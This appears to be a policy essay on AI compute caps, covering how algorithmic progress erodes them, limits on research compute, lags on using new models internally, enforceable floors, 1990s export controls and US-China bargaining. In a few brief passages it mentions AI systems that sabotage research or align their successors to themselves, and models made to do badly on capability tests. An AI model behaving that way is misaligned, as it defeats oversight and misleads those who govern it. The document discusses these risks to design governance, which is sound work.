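A limit set as a share of a company's total compute allows more research as that total grows. If the total rose fourfold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, then after about 13 months 15 percent of it would equal the original 66 percent. The company could then do as much research as on the day the rule began, though still less than it would have done without the rule.

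Better methods loosen the share limit further, since the same chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers. Suppose the compute needed for an experiment falls threefold each year while total compute grows fourfold. To hold the amount of research constant, the parties would have to cut the share twelvefold each year, from 15 percent to 1.25 percent in the first. A cap on run size would have to fall only threefold, because growth in the number of chips doesn't loosen it. Even a constant amount of research keeps producing better models, so the share limit controls the pace of progress without setting a ceiling on how capable models become.

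*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the case for a falling share. In its model, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the growth rate of task length. A fixed share doesn't change how fast compute grows, so it would delay progress once, and progress would then return to its old rate. The model assumes that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, an assumption the paper calls contestable. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

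An absolute limit would at least stop new chips from loosening the rule. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research, with a progressive tax below it. Better methods would still erode that cap, much as they erode a cap on single runs, but companies would find those methods more slowly.

### Deciding what counts as research

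Under the November proposal, companies would log every job on their chips and convert the time used into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Each company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

In the proposal's supplements, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined cheat could defeat this basic method, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for research could be using 21 percent. Audits have to be more accurate as the research share falls, because at the 5 percent left over in the August proposal, the same error would more than double the research compute.

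Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly including a harmless project is less harmful than missing a real capabilities project. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for an audit of compute, but it leaves discoveries that need little compute almost unrestricted. Many of the innovations Barnett catalogued would have fitted within even a very small share of compute.

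The effect also depends on which use of compute is cut. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), extra chips for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research, but new capabilities are delayed only if the chips come from capabilities research. Taking them from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the baseline case, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. This is some evidence that more safety research could matter more than delay. But the regulator in the model may delay each capability only for a limited time, so the result is weak evidence about a pause of many years.

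### Only older models as researchers

Lifland and colleagues also proposed limiting which AI systems may do AI research. For example, companies could be allowed to use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. They could still train and sell better models, but couldn't immediately use them to build the next ones. Lifland and colleagues see another benefit in the delay, because AI systems able to sabotage research, or to align their successors to themselves, would get the chance later.

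Nobody has to estimate g to apply this rule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, models nine months old are behind the newest by a factor of about 5. If the pace of progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, they are behind by a factor of 27. The rule becomes stricter when progress speeds up, whereas a schedule of cuts becomes too loose. The rule slows research but doesn't stop it, because the permitted models still improve every month.

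A lag can instead allow any model no more capable than the company's best from nine months ago, a version that *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions. Efficiency matters again under this version, because a company could train a new model that matches the old one's ability but needs much less compute to run, and then run many more copies. A freeze, which bars any model above a fixed capability level from AI research, has the same weakness. It also gives companies a reason to make their newest models do badly on capability tests.

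The waits that companies have discussed are much shorter than nine months. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates waits of 60 and 14 days in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and finds that they delay superintelligence by 126 and 37 days respectively. The delays are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

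A waiting period could also lengthen over time. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the wait start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90. Developers would file a short fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, and use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait would lengthen because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together. Algorithmic progress alone would not require a longer wait.

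Two AI Futures Project researchers who helped to design both rules, writing under the forum names elifland and romeo, rate research caps as similarly good to lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more effect in the long run, presumably because it matters more as AI does more of the work. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

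An age rule has the same accounting problem. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors would have to know what all the chips were doing, whether the rule was set in shares or months.

### Plan A: more compute, controlled methods

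*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let the world's computing power keep growing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training models below a capability ceiling, which the two states raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on alignment.

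Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they have to publish them. A joint body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. According to Forethought, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030, while total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, S = k ln F + q, a falling cap reduces training compute (F) to offset growth in the quality of methods (q). Plan A aims to keep q constant and raise capability by increasing F. If this worked, nobody would have to lower a compute limit to offset better algorithms.

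There are several reasons to prefer growth in hardware to better algorithms. Inspectors can monitor data centers, but a new algorithm can leak to a secret project and let it do more with its few chips. Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as a huge model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in internal numbers nobody can read. Finally, the plan needs a lot of compute to run the AI systems that would work on alignment.

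Alexander also argues that a long halt would be dangerous. The agreement might collapse, a state might use its hidden chips to reach an intelligence explosion after a decade or more, and better chips and algorithms might eventually make dangerous training possible on academic hardware. The plan is therefore to do alignment research while the agreement holds.

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would run 25 times as fast and could be over in two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and could be over in less than a day. A state that broke the deal could also start using all the banned algorithms at once,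 because companies would have published them.

Plan A would put each side's chips within the other's reach. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would need regular permission from the rival state to keep working. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this, because both sides would lose their data centres, whereas both would keep them if they resumed racing. It leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories and slow, controlled progress in software. States could later add hardware if this approach proved too risky, but they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they had already built.

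Other critics object that Plan A does too little about research that needs hardly any compute. If someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI, the rules would put it in the public domain. The Consortium could forbid its use in monitored data centres, but not on the chips it had failed to find. The plan's defenders can reply that companies have less reason to look for methods their rivals may copy, and that many methods are of little use without a large cluster. The Transformer supports both sides, because it took little compute to invent but helps most in large runs. The objection is therefore strongest for methods that take little compute to find and also work at small scale, such as improving the training data.

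### Which numbers would still have to fall

A limit on the share of compute used for research never needs revising if it is set at zero. Lifland and colleagues' simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. More recently, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal. Any share above zero would still have to fall every year to keep the amount of research constant, and faster than a cap on run size would. An absolute cap on research compute would also have to fall, but more slowly.

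A rule based on the age of models avoids a numerical limit that has to fall over time, as long as the parties only need to slow progress rather than stop it. Parties who want a fixed ceiling could freeze the capability of AI researchers or limit pretraining loss, but they would then depend on tests that companies have reasons to fail.

Plan A replaces the falling compute cap with repeated decisions about which algorithms to allow. If the Consortium lost control of the algorithms, states would have to cut compute after all, from a level up to 10,000 times that of 2030. All of these rules also need a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, and better algorithms make that limit less effective too.

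## Does a falling cap eventually become unenforceable?

Inspectors can find a training run that fills a data centre, but they can't check every room that holds a few chips, so the cap has an enforceable floor, the lowest level they could police. If the cap falls below that floor, someone could train a prohibited model on ordinary unmonitored hardware with little risk of discovery. A cap that keeps falling eventually reaches the floor, which rises as hardware improves.

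Leaving the cap where it was wouldn't help, since that would simply make the dangerous small runs legal.

### When the cap meets the floor

The floor, F, depends on how much uninspected hardware someone can have and how long they can use it unnoticed:

F = N × s × τ

N is the number of chips in the largest uninspected cluster, s is the number of useful operations each chip performs in a day, and τ is the longest run, in days, that could escape notice. Suppose that the capacity of unmonitored hardware grows by a factor of h each year, while the cap falls by a factor of g to offset better methods. The two meet after T years, when C(0)/g^T = F(0) × h^T. Solving for T gives

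T = ln(C(0)/F(0)) / (ln g + ln h)

MIRI's draft allows up to sixteen H100s to run uninspected, and that many would take about 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The draft counts chips by their performance, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance and h is 1 for anyone who keeps to the limit. The table shows how many years pass before the cap reaches the floor.

| Longest run that could escape notice | Floor today (FLOP) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
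|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 × 10^22 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 90 days | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 5 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 years | 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a two-year run could escape notice, MIRI's initial cap of 10^24 FLOP is already the lowest that could be enforced. The lowest enforceable cap may be even higher, because a cluster of 100 H100s, if it could also stay hidden, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days.

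The parties could respond by shrinking the permitted cluster as the cap falls, so that a run at the cap always takes two years. The permitted number of H100s after t years would be 16/g^t. At g = 3, it would be about five after one year and drop below one after 2.5 years. At g = 6 it would drop below one after 1.5 years, and at g = 60 after eight months. Once the limit was below one, a university that owned a single H100 would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

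### A single gaming card

The next concern is the graphics card in a home computer. This estimate assumes that a gaming card does a tenth as much useful work as an H100, and that the work a buyer gets for the price of one card doubles every two years, as the price performance of AI chips did between 2006 and 2021. That makes h about 1.4. Today, one such card could complete about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in two years, or 2.6 × 10^20 in 30 days. The figures below show how many years a cap starting at 10^24 FLOP would take to fall to what one card can do.

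| Length of the run on one card | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 days | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

These dates are probably too early. A gaming card has much less memory than a data-centre chip, and may not have enough to train a model of the most efficient size. Some methods also save less compute in small runs, so g may be lower there. The card's owner also has to know the best methods. Scharre (2024) points out in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that leading companies had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models, and that capabilities would spread more slowly if better algorithms became less widely available.

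Hidden runs may still be unable to produce a dangerous model when the cap falls below the floor. If the cap is a factor of m below the level at which models become dangerous, hidden runs take another ln m / (ln g + ln h) years to reach that level. With m = 100 and h = 1.4, this adds 3.2 years at g = 3 and 2.2 years at g = 6. The cap would still bind companies that obey the law.

### Losing the option

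*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. It rates five of them, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. States may be able to recover chips that have spread too widely, though with difficulty, but they can't erase knowledge of a method.

If progress continues unabated, Barnett expects control through compute to eventually become infeasible, for example when a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, governments would have to track smaller and smaller clusters, which is harder and more intrusive. They may also get no clear warning of the point of no return and recognise it only after passing it, so Barnett wants them to act early. The formula for T doesn't provide this warning either, since it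 gives the date when the cap becomes unenforceable but not the date when that becomes dangerous.

One reader of MIRI's explanation thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours. The reader wanted a plan that would never require enforcing a limit that low, because doing so would be very impractical. MIRI's cap would fall to 10^20 FLOP after 8.4 years at g = 3 and 5.1 years at g = 6. The gaming card assumed above could then finish a run at the cap in under 12 days.

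The reader is right that nobody could enforce a limit of 10^20 FLOP. But if that much compute were already enough to train a dangerous model with today's methods, any compute cap would come too late. If it becomes enough only after years of further progress, a cap could still be useful until then. So a plan to keep cutting the cap indefinitely while research continues freely would fail, but a plan that also slows the research or uses the cap for only a few years could still work.

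### How ordinary computers overtook an export limit

In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States required exporters to get a licence before sending fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, partly because weapons designers can use them to simulate nuclear explosions. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and they kept raising the licensing threshold as ordinary computers got faster. The figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006).

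| Date of change | Speed above which exports needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries; 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military ones from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers in these countries |
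| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. Most of the increase came at the end, with a 27-fold rise for civilian buyers between mid-1999 and January 2002. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

From July 1999 the government's policy was to review the limit every six months, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). A compute cap would also need frequent reviews, but these reviews only ever loosened the control.

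Officials based the 1996 change largely on a study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (1995) tried to define the "limits of controllability", a concept close to an enforceable floor. The team considered six factors: a computer's power, its size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker had sold, whether the maker sold directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. They called a machine uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They expected control to fail about two years after a model went on open sale, because makers lose track of old machines when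 customers replace them.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study in *Export Controls* (1998) for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for never calculating what control would cost. The number of units the study treated as too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own enquiries suggested that China, Russia and similar countries could not readily buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The government issued 395 export licences for computers in 1995 and 42 in 1997.

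Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question in 1998 with Patrick Homer. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* argues that controls work only if important military problems require fast computers, countries of concern can pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because applications that met all three conditions were getting harder to find.

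By 2000, laboratories had linked readily available computers into systems that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit on single machines was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective for this reason, though experts at Los Alamos warned that such systems were harder to operate than to build. The Commerce Department's advisers examined three other performance measures, but none solved the problem.

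Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 2002 increase in the limit on the market and on what the administration believed it could control. They had not based it on military uses, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own needs. The president's report to Congress had predicted that ten companies would soon sell machines of 190,000 MTOPS, but when GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked, only Unisys made one. The State Department replied that high-performance computers could no longer be controlled effectively because countries could link smaller ones together, but an earlier Defense Department analysis had found that linked computers did not match a purpose-built machine.

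The United States raised its limit without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate such controls. The group's limit was still 28,000. The other members agreed to raise it to 190,000 in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to specialised supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure had treated cheap off-the-shelf systems much like custom-built machines of greater military value. Officials meant the new limit to cover only a "controllable class" of expensive machines, and when setting it they took into account the systems China had already built from ordinary parts. The limit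 went up in 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and again in 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012).

### What the export limit suggests about AI

The government kept its limit enforceable by raising it, which meant giving up control of computers that still had military uses. GAO cites a 2001 finding by the National Nuclear Security Administration that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit had passed that level for civilian buyers in 1999 and for military buyers in 2000. Parties to a compute cap would be similarly tempted to stop lowering it at the floor, even if models trained with less compute were becoming dangerous.

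They would also have less time. The amount of computing useful to a nuclear designer presumably changed little, so the gap closed mainly because the limit doubled each year. With AI, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls while hardware improves, so if g is 3 and h is 1.4, the gap closes by a factor of about 4 each year.

A compute cap could last longer than this comparison implies, for two reasons. First, American companies wanted to sell computers to the countries covered by the export limit, and feared losing sales to foreign rivals. Under an AI agreement that bound all the main producers, no company would lose sales to a rival outside it. Second, the export limit applied to individual machines, and officials often didn't know what happened to them after export. In early 2002, more than 700 checks on computers in China were still outstanding. MIRI's draft would keep most chips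 in places that inspectors can visit.

Another lesson is that the parties should give inspectors the money to test the floor themselves. American officials repeatedly relied on computer makers' forecasts of what would soon be widely available, and the Commerce Department told GAO that it lacked the resources to do its own assessments. AI companies would have the same reason to exaggerate how hard a low cap was to enforce. Inspectors could test the floor by, for instance, measuring how many undeclared clusters of different sizes they find.

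### Controlling chip production

The simplest way to keep the floor from rising is to control who gets new chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that hardware is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. Barnett adds that so few factories make the chips that tracking new ones is considerably easier than finding those already sold. That advantage could shrink if someone found a way to make advanced chips without huge factories, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

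Barnett would therefore limit exports of chip-making equipment and discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent access to data centres instead. This would keep h close to 1 for data-centre chips. Extending the policy to gaming cards would be far more intrusive, because their buyers are mostly ordinary consumers.

Even perfect control of production would have a limited effect, because it leaves g unchanged. At g = 6, if gaming cards stopped improving tomorrow, the cap would take 2.8 years instead of 2.4 to fall to the amount of compute one card can supply in two years. Production control alone could keep the cap above the floor only if the capacity of unmonitored hardware shrank as fast as methods improved. At g = 3, two-thirds of that capacity would have to disappear every year.

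Future chips could instead have built-in meters that count and report their operations, which might make even a single chip easy to monitor. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. At g = 6, it would take 3.9 years for the cap to fall below what a single gaming card can do in 30 days. Meters would arrive in time only if chip companies had started work well before the agreement, or if algorithmic progress was slower than most estimates suggest. They also wouldn't help with monitoring older chips, which lack them.

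### Limiting research

Slower algorithmic progress helps much more, because ln g is the larger term in the formula. If restrictions on research cut the pace of progress to a tenth, a g of 6 would fall to about 1.2. The table shows how long the cap would then take to fall to the amount of computation one gaming card can do in two years.

| Measures in force | g | h | Years until the cap reaches one card |
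|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cap only | 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Gaming cards stop improving | 6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Research slows to a tenth of its pace | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1 | 28 |

Once research slows, hardware becomes the larger part of the problem, and controlling chip production almost triples the time. Slowing research and controlling chip production are therefore much more effective together than separately. The export controls had no equivalent, since nobody tried to stop engineers from making computers faster.

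The tenfold reduction is only an illustration and may not be achievable. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests that they track researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a state would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But states that refuse to open military data centres to inspection may also refuse to open classified research programmes, and even a state with no such programme would have to convince others that it had none. Tracking people will also achieve much less if AI systems can do the research.

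### Using the cap to buy time

A cap can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. Scharre expects limits on compute to slow the spread of AI capabilities without stopping it. He projects that better algorithms and hardware will together cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. That is close to the combined rate at g = 3 and h = 1.4. Scharre estimates that developers without access to new chips could match former frontier models after only two or three years.

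The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a cap could delay a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that the lowest enforceable limit is what one gaming card can do in two years. If the parties keep shrinking the permitted cluster until they reach that limit, a hidden run could produce such a model after 6.7 years at g = 3, 4.5 years at g = 6 or 3.7 years at g = 10. A dangerous level ten times higher would add 1.6, 1.1 or 0.9 years, respectively.

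*H200*, Lewis's critical look back at American export controls, argues that such controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage. This is a serious criticism of a policy meant to keep one country ahead, but it matters less for a universal cap meant to delay dangerous models wherever they might appear.

Four or five years could be enough to develop chip meters or better ways to control AI systems, or to negotiate limits on research. If the parties don't plan for any of these, they will face the same danger later, with better algorithms and more chips in private hands. An agreement meant to delay the danger should therefore state what the time is for. It should also base its deadline on a g of 10 or more, because the parties may not notice when the cap has stopped working.

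### Defences built with larger models

The last reply is that people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters, but people who obey the law will have stronger models by then. Governments could use those stronger models to find software flaws before attackers do, for example, or to prepare vaccines and treatments.

A cap that falls as fast as methods improve works against this plan. The best lawful model has C/F times as much effective compute as the best model someone could train in secret. Under MIRI's draft, with hidden runs of up to 90 days, that ratio starts at about eight. It falls to one when the cap reaches the floor, which is when the defences would be needed most. Defenders could still use models that companies had trained before the agreement, some with a hundred times more compute than the cap allows, and they could run far more copies than someone with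 a few hidden chips.

The parties could preserve a larger lead by allowing bigger training runs for defensive work in monitored facilities. But they would be building the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. That may be acceptable if the main danger is that people misuse AI to make weapons or attack computers, since a government can keep such a model under guard. It is much less acceptable if the danger is that nobody can control the model.

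GAO made a similar proposal for computer exports in 2000. It found that the limit no longer worked and recommended that the Defense Department determine which countermeasures the country needed against rivals that obtained faster computers, with or without a licence. The Defense and Commerce departments answered that they were already reviewing similar issues, but could not provide documents showing this. In 2002 GAO reported that the departments had still not complied with similar recommendations, and by then the limit was almost seven times higher. Governments that intend to rely on defences against AI would need to fund and test them while the cap still works.

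## Which states would gain or lose as the cap falls?

A cap on raw operations is the same for every country, but it hurts some more than others. A state with many chips can no longer use them for very large training runs, while a state with unusually efficient methods keeps its advantage because it gets more out of however many operations the cap allows.

### Two states and two cuts

Suppose state A can put 10^26 FLOP into its largest training run, ten times as much as state B, but B's methods are three times as efficient as A's. The table shows the effective compute of the best model each state could lawfully train, measured against A's methods. The first limit is too high to affect either state. The parties then cut it tenfold, and later tenfold again. For simplicity, neither state's methods improve in the meantime.

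| Limit | A, limit on raw operations | B, limit on raw operations | A, limit on effective compute | B, limit on effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

If the cap limits raw operations, the first cut reduces A's effective compute by nine-tenths and leaves B's unchanged. A goes from leading by a factor of 3.3 to trailing by a factor of 3. The second cut reduces both states' effective compute by the same proportion, so B still leads by a factor of 3. A therefore has much more reason to resist the first cut than the second.

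If the cap limits effective compute, the first cut makes the two states equal, because B's algorithms are three times as efficient and B may now use only a third as many operations as A. But inspectors would have to measure B's efficiency, which is difficult, and B would have a reason to hide it.

The states may also disagree about how fast the cap should fall. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 raw operations and falls sixfold a year, which offsets B's algorithmic progress. A's methods improve only threefold a year, so its effective compute halves every year while B's stays constant. After two years, B's lead has grown from threefold to twelvefold.

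A could still use its chips to run ten times as many copies of its models as B and to test more ideas in small experiments. Those experiments might eventually give A the better methods, and a cap on raw operations would then protect A's advantage instead of B's. Restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, would make it harder for A to catch up this way.

### The United States and China

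The United States has far more AI compute than China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly seven to one. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is unlikely to close the gap soon. It will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Smuggling wouldn't help enough, since Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

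Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips they held. It puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

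How much this gap matters depends on the cap. The table below shows how long each site would take to complete one run at the cap, if all its chips worked on that run as efficiently as MIRI assumes for a small cluster.

| Cap (FLOP) | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | About 5 months | 10 days |
| 10^26 | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| 10^25 | 1.4 days | 2.5 hours |
| 10^24 | 3.5 hours | 15 minutes |

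Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest in the published proposals, China could match an American training run only by using its best site for one model for months. Under a cap of 10^24, either country could finish the largest legal run in an afternoon, so the American lead in chips would make almost no difference to the size of a legal run.

It is less clear which country has the more efficient methods. Wang estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead. If g is 3, effective compute is expected to grow twelvefold a year without a cap, so this lead equals a 3.5- to 6.5-fold advantage in effective compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make Chinese methods between half as efficient as American ones and equally efficient. If the national ratio of nine to one is a better guide to the size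 of training runs, Chinese methods are 1.4 to 2.6 times more efficient.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports the more favourable view of China, describing Chinese researchers as extremely inventive with far less computing power. But some of this efficiency came from outside China. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier partly by training on the outputs of American models and by using smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad. In November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved to cut off all three.

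A cap on raw operations would shrink the American lead but preserve part of it if American methods are better, and could put China ahead if Chinese methods are better. Each government knows more about its own companies' methods than about its rival's, and would wonder why the rival was willing to sign.

The cap would also take from each country something it expects to have later. Yew and Wen (2026) report that China's huge expansion of its electricity supply could help it narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Under a low cap, China could use that electricity to run models but not to train larger ones. The United States would also keep its advantage in running models, which Parrack compares to having nine times as many AI workers. Keeping that advantage is probably the best argument for the cap that an American negotiator could make at home, but it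 holds only if the agreement leaves the use of existing models largely unrestricted.

### Countries with few chips

A low cap makes it easier for most other countries to train the best new model the law allows. Many governments could afford a million-dollar training run at MIRI's cap, but almost none could afford to train a model at today's frontier.

But those countries would still be behind the companies that had trained larger models before the agreement and could go on using them. A fixed cap would let newcomers catch up within a few years, but a cap that fell as fast as methods improved would make the head start permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar in that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the other members have promised not to acquire.

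Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states anyway. It could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if that failed. They acknowledge that the two powers need the other states, because if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better methods enable more countries to break the agreement. Smaller states could therefore demand more for their cooperation over time. Rented computing is unlikely to satisfy a government that wants to build its own models, so the agreement might have to give such states a share in the older, stronger models.

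### Why the first number is worth fighting over

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because each can punish the other for cheating, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms.

Fearon's model has two phases. Two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt. Each would accept either one over none, but they prefer different ones, and both pay a cost while they hold out. Once one gives in, they have to keep the agreement, although each could gain for a while by cheating. In slightly altered notation, a state keeps its word if

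r × d ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is how heavily it discounts the future, d is how long its rival takes to detect and answer cheating, a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the yearly cost of having no cooperation, and z is what the state gets each year from the agreement. Patient states and quick inspections make this easier to satisfy. A lopsided agreement makes it harder, because the state with the worse terms gains less by complying.

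Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. If neither side gives in at once, the expected time to agreement is

T = s / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)]

where s is the difference between the two agreements and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of going without one, on a scale where the yearly benefits of cooperation add up to 1. In Fearon's example, s is 1, each cost is 5 and r is 10 percent a year. The states then take a year on average, with a 63 percent chance of agreeing within the first year. If r were 5 percent, they would take two years.

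Suppose two governments disagree over whether a cap should start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. If the cap is fixed and g is 3, the government that wanted the higher number loses little by giving in, because after 2.1 years methods are ten times more efficient and 10^24 FLOP allows the capability that 10^25 would have allowed at signing. If the cap falls threefold a year, the government never reaches that capability, because every later cap is a tenth of what it would have been. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a constant yearly loss that lasts forever weighs about five times as much as one that ends after 2.1 years. By Fearon's logic, negotiators would fight much harder over the starting value of a falling cap.

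They would also be fighting over a number that loosened by a factor of g with every year they held out.

Tingley found a related result in later work on bargaining and war. If a state expects its bargaining position to weaken, then the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly conflict now. A government that expected each cut in the cap to leave it further behind would be in much the same situation, and might prefer to keep racing.

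The main weakness of Fearon's model is that it allows only two possible agreements. But governments could also compromise at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one could accept a lower cap in return for a concession on something else. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer and know each other's position, standard models predict immediate agreement. Long delays can still occur when each side has private information, because a state can prove that it can manage without a deal by holding out. AI companies keep their methods secret, so negotiations over a compute cap probably fit the private information case better.

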